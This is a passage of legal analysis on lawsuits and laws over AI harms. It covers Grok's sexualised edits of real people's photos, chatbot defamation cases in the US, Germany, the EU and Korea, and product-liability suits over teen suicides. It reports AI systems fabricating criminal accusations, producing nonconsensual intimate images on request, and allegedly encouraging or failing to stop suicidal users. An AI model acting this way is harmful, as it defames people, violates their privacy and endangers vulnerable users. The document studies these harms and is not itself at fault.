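xAI, the maker of Grok, also owned the social network X, and Elon Musk merged xAI into SpaceX in February 2026. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes how Grok's image editing worked on X. From December 2024, premium subscribers could tag Grok under a post and ask it to edit the picture, and Grok would publish the result as a reply. In December 2025, X opened image generation to all users. People began asking Grok to undress strangers, and the results appeared under the victims' photographs.

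The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated the total at about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studied the account for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. Bot Mutiny notes that both outside estimates reached the courts second-hand, in a plaintiff's complaint.

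On 8 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Plaintiffs say this turned the abuse into a source of revenue, because Grok answered requests with an invitation to subscribe, according to ClassAction.org's *Grok Lawsuit Alleges xAI has Intentionally Capitalized on Sexually Explicit, Non-Consensual AI*. They also say non-subscribers could still make the images in the separate Grok app and post them on X. About a week later X said it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok on the platform to put real people in revealing clothing. The company now says its image tool has "rigorous protections" against sexualised pictures of real people, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

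Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, founder of MuslimGirl.com, says that Grok removed her hijab and put her in lingerie in images made at users' request. She reported the images around 2 January, four months before the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty was due to take effect in the United States. She alleges that X hid them only from her, and some remained public in March. Even if the duty had applied, many of the bikini pictures would have fallen outside the Act's definition of intimate images.

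European regulators could act against the company without identifying any user. On 26 January the European Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform. *Elon Musk's xAI sued again* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that Ireland's Data Protection Commission followed on 17 February with an inquiry into the use of Europeans' personal data to make the images. In Korea, the media regulator asked X in January for a plan to protect minors from sexual content made with Grok.

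### The suits against xAI

Private plaintiffs in the United States combined claims about their likeness with claims that Grok is a defective product. The table covers four of the suits.

| Suit | Plaintiffs | Likeness and privacy claims | Product claims | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *St. Clair v. xAI*, January 2026 | Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children | New York Civil Rights Law, sections 51 and 52-c | Design, manufacturing and warning defects | Emergency relief denied; transferred to Texas |
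| *Doe v. xAI*, 23 January 2026 | Proposed class of people whose photographs Grok altered | California section 3344; appropriation; intrusion | Design and manufacturing defects | Remains in California |
| *Doe 1 v. xAI*, 16 March 2026 | Proposed class of people shown as minors | California section 3344 | Design defect | Amended to add a second developer |
| *Al-Khatahtbeh v. xAI*, 18 November 2026 | Amani Al-Khatahtbeh | California section 1708.86 | Design defect; failure to warn | Newly filed |

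The publicity claims are the weakest because subscribers were paying for the ability to alter anyone's photograph, though the plaintiffs can argue that xAI made money from a feature that used their faces. Al-Khatahtbeh did not bring a publicity claim. She relied on section 1708.86, which does not require commercial use and allows much higher damages. That section raises the question of what a company knows when its software makes the picture automatically. Her best evidence of knowledge is her own report to X, after which the company can hardly claim it thought she had consented.

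All four suits plead design defect, the theory that a product's design made it unreasonably dangerous. This theory focuses on the safeguards xAI chose rather than on the user who typed the request. The plaintiffs in *Doe* allege that Google and OpenAI filter sexual and abusive material out of their training data and that xAI does not, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. If they can prove this, they can cite that filtering as an example of a safer design.

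The minors' suit also uses federal statutes on child sexual abuse material, which allow victims to sue. According to the plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, the amended complaint names the image-model developer Stability AI because nudify apps run on models it released openly, allegedly after training them on abuse material. This claim will be harder to win than the one against xAI, which controlled Grok at every step, because Stability AI never ran the apps or saw the requests.

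Section 230 is likely to be a central dispute. Al-Khatahtbeh argues that a prompt is only "a request for material" and that Grok made the pictures and posted them from its own account. These facts are better for a plaintiff than those in *Bouck*, where scammers published the adverts that Meta's tool helped write. They are also better than those of the Suno plaintiffs, because nobody disputes whom an altered photograph depicts.

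Judges have so far ruled mostly on procedure. X's terms direct users to sue in northern Texas, and xAI asked Judge Casey Pitts in San José to send *Doe* there or pause it during related criminal proceedings. It argued that the three plaintiffs who use X had accepted the terms by clicking a "Got it" button. Their lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens. The fourth plaintiff, whose images never appeared on X, alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images of her as a minor. The judge refused to move or pause the case, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports, and had earlier let the plaintiffs keep their names secret.

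St. Clair has fared worse. The federal judge in New York denied her an emergency order in January, and in July refused to delay the transfer of her case to Texas while she challenged it, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). xAI is also suing her in Texas, claiming she broke its terms of service by suing in New York (Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*). A victim with fewer resources might give up.

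State governments do not face that obstacle. On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon filed the first state suits over Grok, alleging that the company misled people about its safety while promoting a "spicy mode" that could sexualise photographs of real people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). Virginia is relying on its Consumer Protection Act and seeks up to $2,500 per violation (Blair and Lewis, 2026, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*). That statute lets the state focus on what xAI told the public, whereas Virginia's 2019 deepfake offence would have required proof of an intent to harass or coerce, which is a poor fit for a company selling subscriptions.

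xAI blames its users and has begun suing some who, it says, evaded its filters. Police have also arrested several people for making child abuse images with Grok, in some cases after X reported them, as Masnick notes on Techdirt. These arrests show that criminal law can work against individual users when the company keeps records and hands them over.

### Minnesota's ban on the tools

Minnesota has gone further than any other state by making providers responsible for what their tools can do. Its law, in force from 1 August 2026, forbids website operators and software developers to let users turn a photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate body part that was not visible in the original. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* (2026). Victims could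 sue even if no one had published the image.

xAI sued three days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it, finding that xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. In *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, Klasfeld (2026) reports that the US Justice Department had supported the company. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, suspended the law during xAI's appeal, in a single sentence without reasons.

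Masnick, himself a critic of Grok, calls the law "ridiculously overbroad". It is broad because it regulates what tools can do. A ban on tools also affects lawful uses, such as a consenting adult altering her own photograph, whereas a law against publishing fake nude pictures applies to an identifiable act with a victim. But a law limited to publication would not help the teacher until the picture was already online. The Eighth Circuit's eventual ruling should indicate how much a state can regulate before publication.

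## Defamation by chatbots in the United States, the EU and Korea

In the hypothetical case, a chatbot falsely told someone who asked about the singer that a court had convicted her of fraud. Her claim is for defamation rather than violation of her right of publicity, because the answer neither imitated her nor used her name to sell anything. In most US states she has to show that the defendant made a false and damaging statement of fact about her, that it reached at least one other person, that the defendant was at fault, and that she suffered harm.

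Falsity is easy to prove here, since anyone can look up a conviction. Many states also presume harm when the statement concerns a serious crime. An answer in a private chat can count as publication, which in defamation law only requires communication to one person other than the claimant. The singer will have difficulty finding that person. If she types the question herself, nobody else has seen the answer, and only the company has records of what it showed to other people.

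The degree of fault a claimant must prove depends on who the claimant is. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials have had to prove actual malice, and the Supreme Court soon extended the rule to public figures such as the singer. Actual malice does not require spite, only that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, by publishing it despite serious doubts. The evidence must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than in most civil cases. A private person usually has to prove only negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable publisher would have.

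Actual malice describes a person's state of mind, and a chatbot's sentence has no human author whose doubts a court could examine. Asking whether the model knew the sentence was false therefore doesn't help much. Anthropic researchers reported in 2022 that large models could often predict whether their own answers were right, and a claimant could argue that a company is careless if it has such a signal and ignores it. That argument fits negligence better than actual malice because it concerns how the company designed its product.

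### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI over a false statement by ChatGPT, in the first US case of its kind to end in a judgment. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint in a lawsuit that had nothing to do with Walters. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), the summary falsely described it as a complaint against Walters for fraud and embezzlement. Riehl was on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, the gun-rights group involved in the real lawsuit. He knew within 90 minutes that the summary was wrong and never published it.

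OpenAI argued early on that ChatGPT was a tool, not a publisher. Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host* reports that Judge Tracie Cason, of a Georgia state court, let the suit continue in a one-page order with little explanation. On 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, she gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) identifies three independent reasons for the decision.

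Cason held, first, that the summary had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as a statement of "actual facts". Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes invented things. The lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data, and ChatGPT had at one point responded that it could not open his link. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) had called the information "obviously erroneous". This part of the ruling depends heavily on Riehl's circumstances. The person who asked about the singer had no inside knowledge, and a fraud conviction is not an absurd claim about a celebrity.

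Cason also found no fault under either standard. The negligence standard compares the defendant with a reasonable publisher of similar skill and experience. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes that Walters gave no evidence of what such a publisher would have done. His lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason replied, as ABA Journal reports, that a publisher is not negligent just because it knows it can make a mistake. Otherwise even the most careful developer would be liable for running a large language model, and that would be strict liability.

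The judge rejected the argument Walters made, but a claimant could make a narrower one. For example, an expert could testify that a reasonable developer would stop its chatbot from summarising a document it had failed to open. Walters called no expert to challenge OpenAI's, who said the company led the industry in reducing errors. In his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Eric Goldman points out that when courts judge a market leader by industry practice, it largely sets its own standard, which smaller developers may struggle to meet.

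Finally, Walters could not recover damages. He admitted under questioning that he had lost nothing, and he could not seek punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. Goldman thinks the suit was so weak that it offers little guidance for stronger ones.

The ruling's treatment of disclaimers has attracted the most attention. AEI, a Washington think tank, published a comment arguing that the outcome encourages AI companies to be open about their products' flaws. In its terms, OpenAI tells users not to treat output as their only source of facts. However, a warning attached to every answer does not help readers identify the wrong ones, and a newspaper could not escape liability by printing "may contain errors" on its front page. Goldman observes that if a general disclaimer were always enough, there would be no grounds left to sue.

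A claimant's own use of a company's products can also keep a defamation claim out of court. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft in 2023 because its Bing search engine mixed up his biography with that of Jeffrey Battle, a man convicted of plotting to fight against the United States. In 2024 a federal judge in Maryland sent the dispute to private arbitration.

### Starbuck's suits against Meta and Google

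The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025. Its chatbot had falsely described him as a participant in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and he said that it had also accused him of Holocaust denial and of pleading guilty to a crime. According to Fortune, Starbuck said that Meta then blocked his name, but users could still ask the chatbot about news stories that mentioned him. Meta settled in August 2025 and made him an adviser on political bias in its AI. The settlement left the legal questions open. *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* reports that no US court had by then awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

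In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the most detailed American opinion on chatbot defamation so far, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss Starbuck's $15 million suit. Starbuck says he first complained in December 2023, when Google's Bard chatbot linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee who corresponded with him about it wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. On 31 July and 12 August 2025 he sent two written notices, which Google's legal department received. The suit covers 22 later outputs, dated between 14 August and 17 October, including false claims that women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had shot a man in the leg.

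Google assumed, for purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory, so the court in Adams did not decide whether a chatbot's output counts as the company's own statement. The parties argued about publication, actual malice and damages.

On publication, Google objected that Starbuck had not identified who received the 22 outputs. He pointed to two people who had approached him about things they had read, and to an output that gave 2,843,917 as the number of users the chatbot had misinformed about him. Google replied that he could not call the chatbot unreliable and then rely on its figure. Adams let the figure stand because Delaware judges ask at this stage only whether a claim is conceivable. The figure is still poor evidence. A chatbot normally has no access to other people's conversations, so the number is probably invented, like the accusations. Google's own records should show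 how many people saw the accusations. That matters because Google says Starbuck deliberately misused its tools to produce them, as *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reports.

Google also relied on *Walters*, but Adams distinguished it. Cason had ruled on evidence about Riehl, the warnings he had received and OpenAI's precautions, and Adams had no such record. She refused to assume that any particular user had seen a Google disclaimer. Cason had also counted Riehl's disbelief of the summary against Walters, but in Delaware it is enough that a third party would understand the statement as defamatory.

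To argue actual malice, Starbuck relied partly on another output, which described the chatbot as having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but would not rule it out before discovery. This output is open to the same doubt as the figure of 2.8 million users, because a model's description of its own design may be made up. Starbuck's notices to Google are a better basis for his case.

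### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, is a more typical victim. In September 2024 its employees found that Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, falsely described the company as being sued by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. Google's search box also suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed the company's name.

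Wolf River Electric's complaint in *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025) goes through the sources that Google cited. One was the attorney general's announcement of a 2022 lawsuit, which listed ten parties but not Wolf River. Another was a local news report on the same lawsuit, which did not mention Wolf River either. Google's system had apparently attached a true story about other solar companies to the company the user had asked about.

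Wolf River can also name readers who acted on the false statement. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024 and that former customers gave the supposed lawsuit as their reason. One customer withdrew from a $150,000 contract in March 2025. Wolf River estimated its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later its total damages at $110 million to $210 million, figures it would still have to prove.

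In January 2026, federal judge Jeffrey Bryan sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had moved it to federal court too late. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), law professor Eugene Volokh considers the claim much stronger than earlier ones because the plaintiff does not appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of financial loss.

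If Volokh is right about Wolf River's status, the company needs to prove only negligence. It still needs evidence of what a careful operator would have done, which Walters lacked, but the facts of its case suggest an answer. Google's system had access to the cited pages, and checking whether they mentioned Wolf River at all would have exposed the error. That check is much easier than ensuring that a chatbot never invents anything.

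### Notice as proof of fault

The actual malice rule would defeat most claims by well-known people if they had to show that someone at the company doubted a sentence before the model generated it. Volokh proposed a way around this in 2023. If the singer writes to the company, quotes the false sentence and encloses proof that she has no conviction, the people who handle her letter then know that the sentence is false. If they could stop the chatbot from repeating it but do nothing, the company knowingly publishes a false statement the next time the chatbot repeats it.

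The argument works better against a chatbot than against a newspaper. Courts judge actual malice as of the time of publication, and in *Sullivan* the Supreme Court did not accept the newspaper's later refusal to retract as adequate proof of it. But a chatbot generates a new answer for each user, so a letter can arrive after one publication and before thousands of others. Starbuck's letters to Google came before all 22 outputs in his suit. The argument remains open after *Walters* because Walters never complained to OpenAI before suing.

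Adams held that none of Google's objections justified ending the case before discovery. One objection was that Starbuck had not described what his notices contained. She answered that they might have listed the same 22 statements. That seems unlikely, since the statements vary widely and Starbuck dates every one of them after the notices. If he had complained only about the claim that he took part in the Capitol riot, Google would hardly have known that its chatbot would later say he shot someone. A court could still find recklessness if a company learns that its system keeps generating false accusations of crimes against one person and leaves it running unchanged, but that stretches the idea of knowing that a statement is false.

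The letters also went to Google's legal department. A public figure has to prove that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice, and Google's lawyers do not write its chatbot's answers. Adams was not convinced that the lawyers fall outside the group responsible for policing those answers, since running an AI product is a team effort. A strict version of the rule would let a company avoid having the required knowledge by keeping complaints away from its engineers.

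Another objection is that a publisher can delete an article, but a model has no stored sentence to delete and can repeat the same accusation in different words. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem, but Adams found no authority requiring that explanation. Starbuck's experience with Meta shows that blocking a name can fail. It is hard to call a company reckless if it tries a reasonable filter and some false answers still get through.

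Abuse is a more serious worry. A politician with a real conviction could send the same letter as the singer, and a company that cannot tell which letter is true has a strong incentive to block both answers. Requiring evidence with the notice would reduce this risk. The singer could easily provide it, because court records can show that she has no conviction, but it would be harder for someone who has to disprove a rumour about events that nobody recorded.

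### German injunctions against xAI and Google

German courts can stop a false statement without finding anyone at fault. On 23 September 2025, the Hamburg regional court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over a post by its chatbot Grok on X (LG Hamburg, 2025). Grok had given a user a list of organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included Campact, a German campaign group, and said that a high share of the group's money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any public money. Because the statement was damaging, xAI had to show that it was true, and it submitted nothing to do so.

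The court gave little weight to the use of AI, reasoning that users do not discount Grok's posts merely because software writes them. Grok described its statements as based on facts, so users were likely to trust them more. xAI ran the account and adopted the statements by presenting them there. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* adds that the court based its jurisdiction on the post's clear connection to Germany, not on the general availability of X there. The court issued the short order without a hearing, and it concerns a public post, so it does not settle how the law applies to private chats.

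The ruling by the Munich court LG München I against Google, over false claims about a publisher, covers notice in more detail. The publisher sent Google a lawyer's letter on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not deal with complaints at that email address and referred the publisher to an online form, which the publisher filled in. A similar summary was still appearing on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

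For ordinary search results, German law requires Google to act only when a complaint reveals an obvious violation. The Munich judges suggested that a duty to check AI summaries might also begin only with a complaint, but they refused to limit it to obvious cases. Although Google cannot easily investigate whether a stranger's website is accurate, it can compare its own summary with the pages the summary draws on. It had not done so even after the complaint. A Minnesota judge could use the same reasoning to define reasonable care in the Wolf River case. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the German law firm Grünecker, suggests that what the Munich judges said about the duty to check may matter more to search companies than the finding that the summary was Google's own statement.

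Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the summary did not indicate that it might be unreliable, and that Google could hardly praise the summaries' usefulness if readers had to check every link anyway. Cason took a very different view, though Riehl had received explicit warnings. The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual, because an algorithm's output does not express anyone's convictions and the feature was mainly a commercial service.

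By the hearing, the false summary was gone, and the new one included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The court still granted the injunction because the algorithm could produce the old claims again and Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if it did. But the publisher lost its challenge to the statement that it worked with a debt collector, because that statement was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof and the publisher had not shown that it was false.

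Grünecker prefers the approach of the Berlin court that treated AI summaries of perfume imitations as a search format, and warns that full liability could lead companies to suppress too much. That risk exists, but a duty to compare a challenged summary with its sources is a modest burden and would not require Google to remove a summary that the sources support.

### Accuracy under data protection law

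Individuals in the EU, unlike companies, can also rely on the GDPR. It requires anyone who processes personal data to keep it accurate, and it gives individuals rights to correction and erasure. They do not have to show that anyone else saw the error.

In 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who was not a public figure, asked ChatGPT about himself. It falsely said he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. It also correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. A defamation claim would have been weak because, as far as he knew, nobody else had read the story. In March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a GDPR complaint for him with the data protection authority in Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is not in the EU. The complaint asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the false output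 and adjust its model.

By then, OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to web search, and the chatbot no longer produced the murder story. noyb objected that the false information might remain inside the model. Regulators have disagreed about whether language models store personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that they do not, while the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded later that year that it depends on the model. If the Hamburg view is right, a person can still object to the answer a user sees, but has no right to have the model itself corrected.

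Chatbot errors are difficult to correct. An earlier noyb complaint, from 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block answers about the person but could not correct the date alone. A task force of European regulators stated in May 2024 that warning users about errors is useful but does not satisfy the GDPR's accuracy principle.

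A complaint to a regulator is free, but the regulator controls the timetable and any fine goes to the state. A victim who wants compensation has to sue. In that lawsuit, a company that has broken the GDPR must prove that it was not responsible for the event that caused the damage, whereas the person suing would usually have to prove fault.

### Korea's criminal and civil defamation law

Korean law treats defamation as both a crime and a civil wrong, and a true statement can qualify as either. Under Article 307 of the Criminal Act, a person who publicly makes a factual statement that damages someone's reputation faces up to two years in prison if the statement is true and up to five if it is false. Article 310 exempts true statements made solely in the public interest. The Information and Communications Network Act separately punishes people who intentionally defame others online, with maximum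 sentences of three years for true statements and seven for false ones. In 2021 the Constitutional Court voted five to four to uphold the punishment of true statements.

Neither offence fits a company whose chatbot makes a mistake, because prosecutors would have to find a person who intended the statement. They could more easily charge a user who copied the accusation into a public post knowing it was false. The statement must be public, but the Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 that telling one person can be enough if that person is likely to pass it on.

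Korean civil defamation claims rest on Article 750 of the Civil Act, which requires only negligence. Courts excuse a statement in the public interest if it was true or the defendant had good reason to believe it was. They do not apply the American actual malice rule, so celebrities need not prove a higher degree of fault than other plaintiffs, although the courts allow more room for criticism of public figures. Under Article 764, a court can also order measures to restore the victim's reputation, such as a published correction. Corrections suit newspapers better than chatbots, because a printed correction would probably miss the few users who saw the chatbot's false answer.

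In December 2025 South Korea's National Assembly amended the Network Act to deal with false and manipulated information. Courts can award up to five times the actual loss against certain publishers that deliberately spread it, and the regulator can impose fines of up to 1 billion won on those that repeatedly circulate material a court has found to be false. Journalists' groups opposed the law as a threat to reporting. Because the law focuses on deliberate publication, it would rarely apply to a chatbot's unprompted error. A company that kept repeating a claim after a court had found it false would be at greater risk, if a court classed the company as a publisher under the act.

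### The singer's supposed conviction

The table compares what the singer would have to show in each legal system about the false claim that a court had convicted her.

| Law | Fault | Other people who saw it | What she could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defamation law | Actual malice | At least one | Damages |
| German personality right | None for an injunction | At least one, or an imminent risk that someone will see it | Injunction; money only for a serious infringement |
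| GDPR | None for a regulator's order | Nobody | Correction or erasure; compensation for actual harm |
| Korean Civil Act | Intent or negligence | At least one, if the statement is likely to spread | Damages; court-ordered measures such as a correction |

In the United States, she should first write to both the deployer and the developer. The deployer can filter its own service at once, while a developer that never sees the chats may argue that it has no control over them. If the same accusation appears after her letter, she has evidence of knowledge. Until then, she almost certainly cannot prove actual malice. A judge is also unlikely to order the companies to stop before trial, because the First Amendment strongly disfavours restraining speech in advance.

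She would probably get the quickest result in Germany, provided that someone there had seen the answer or was likely to. The companies would have to prove that a conviction existed, which they could not do. Each repetition after an order could lead to a fine. But she may receive no money if only one user saw the accusation and did not believe it.

The outcome would change if the conviction were real but twenty years old, with the sentence served and the case forgotten. In the United States, her claim would fail because the statement was true. In Germany, she would usually have to accept a true report, although courts sometimes protect people from the revival of old offences. In Korea, she could still sue, and the company would have to persuade the court that telling a curious user about the conviction served the public interest.

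## Product liability for AI in US courts and legislatures

The fan who went to hospital after following a chatbot's wrong answer about a medicine has no claim under likeness or defamation law. The injury is physical, and in the United States product liability usually covers physical injuries from things people buy. In most states, the maker or seller of a defective product is strictly liable for the injuries it causes. Claimants usually add a negligence claim on the same facts in case the strict liability claim fails.

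### The three kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect is a flaw in a single unit, such as a bottle that left the factory with a crack. The maker is liable no matter how careful it was. Software fits this category badly because every customer runs the same program, but the plaintiffs in two of the suits over Grok plead a manufacturing defect. They could argue that a model that breaks its maker's written rules has departed from its intended design, like the cracked bottle.

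A design defect affects every unit, because the plan itself is dangerous. Courts use two tests for it. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a court weighs the design's dangers against its benefits. The claimant usually has to propose a "reasonable alternative design", a safer version that the maker could have adopted at an acceptable cost and would have prevented or reduced the injury.

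States differ on which test applies and what each side must prove. California allows either test. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant there who shows that the design caused her injury can require the maker to prove that its benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's Supreme Court held in 2015 that a claimant need not propose an alternative design. A suit over the same chatbot is therefore easier to bring in those two states than in a state that puts the whole burden on the claimant.

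The California Supreme Court has also limited the consumer-expectations test to cases where people know from everyday use how safe a product should be. Chatbots may be too new for people to know this. Most people would expect a chatbot not to coach a child towards suicide, but few have a settled idea of how often it should give the correct medication dose.

A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning about a risk the maker knew or should have known about. Causation is often hard to prove. In Florida, a user who never read a product's warning, or who already knew of the danger, cannot claim that the warning was inadequate.

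### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability applies only to products. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the common law that most states follow on this point, gives cars, water heaters and chairs as examples. Its 1998 successor covers tangible goods and other things, such as electricity, that sellers distribute in a similar way.

The best-known ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters, and he grew attached to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after the chatbot urged him to "come home". His mother alleged that the app did not check ages, offered no way to report problems or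 filter out indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering and a "typing" signal. The company argued that Character.AI was a service and that product liability does not cover ideas.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Her ruling took a middle course between conflicting precedents. Courts had refused to treat the content of the video game *Mortal Kombat* or of *Dungeons & Dragons* books as a product. But in 2022 a Florida trial court had held that Lyft's app was a product, in a suit by a person struck by a driver whom the app had allegedly distracted. That court reasoned that the complaint was about how the app worked and not about any idea in it. Judges had also split over whether social media was a product.

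The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* overstates the ruling. Judge Conway was deciding whether the suit could continue, and she had to assume the alleged facts were true. Her reading of Florida law as a federal trial judge binds no other court. In 2020, a federal appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion about simpler software, holding that a pretrial algorithm that scores defendants' risk was not a product under New Jersey law.

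### Design choices and protected speech

Conway's distinction between design and content is much harder to apply to the conversations themselves than to an age check, which contains no message. Garcia complained about the app's features and about what its characters said about sex and suicide, and Conway reasoned that the harmful exchanges were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That reasoning could turn almost any complaint about a chatbot's words into a complaint about its design, because design choices affect every sentence it produces.

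Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She said the defendants had compared the output with video game characters and social media posts without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) express anything. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett had asked whether a platform that leaves decisions to an AI tool has itself made an expressive choice.

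Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls this a "punt". A commentator at AEI argues that the output plainly is speech, and that a final ruling to the contrary would deter companies from developing generative AI. The commentator has a point about listeners, who have an interest in reading something whether or not a person wrote it. But calling the output speech would not defeat every claim, because courts award damages for defamatory speech, within limits, and a missing age check is not speech on any view.

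Goldman writes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early rulings like this one may either give plaintiffs false hope or let plaintiffs' lawyers "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". No appeals court has yet had the chance to say which outcome is more likely. Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal immediately, and the parties announced a settlement on largely undisclosed terms on 7 January 2026, according to Rinkerman (2026) in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*. Character.AI has since gone into bankruptcy.

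### Harm that the user chose

A claimant must also show that the defect caused the injury. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, so a defendant's carelessness does not count as the legal cause of the death. An exception for hospitals and others with custody of the person did not help Garcia, because Character.AI did not have custody of her son. Conway instead found a duty under a Florida rule that anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk must take precautions if they can control that risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the dangers, partly from warnings Google's researchers had given about earlier chatbots.

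*Raine v. OpenAI* tests the same point against a general-purpose chatbot. Matthew and Maria Raine sued on 26 August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, in the first suit of its kind against OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that ChatGPT isolated him from the people close to him. They also allege that OpenAI's rules required the model to refuse requests for copyrighted text outright but only to "take extra care" with suicide. If so, OpenAI already used a stricter safeguard for a less dangerous subject, and the Raines can point to that safeguard as an alternative design.

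OpenAI replied that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. A jury could take this as evidence that the safeguard worked as designed, or as evidence that the system repeatedly detected that a boy was in danger and kept talking to him.

*Raine* is still pending in San Francisco Superior Court as part of the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a proceeding in which one judge handles the questions shared by similar California cases. The proceeding began in February 2026 with 12 suits, whose plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave information about self-harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). One suit concerns Zane Shamblin, who was 23. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that his family blames the version of ChatGPT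 that ran on GPT-4o. Design claims are harder to make for adults like him, because age checks and parental controls would not have protected them.

In August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in the ChatGPT product liability cases. The suits target Microsoft as well as OpenAI (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the claimants, announced new suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. In late 2026 KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still described it as an open question whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

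No US jury appears to have given a verdict on a chatbot yet. The closest verdict concerns driving software. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon, which happened when a driver using Tesla's Autopilot system bent down for a dropped phone. The jury put two thirds of the blame on the driver, but Tesla's third and the punitive damages still came to about $243 million. A user's mistake can therefore reduce a company's share of the blame without removing it, at least where the claimants persuade a jury that the design encouraged the mistake.

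#### The Florida State University shooting

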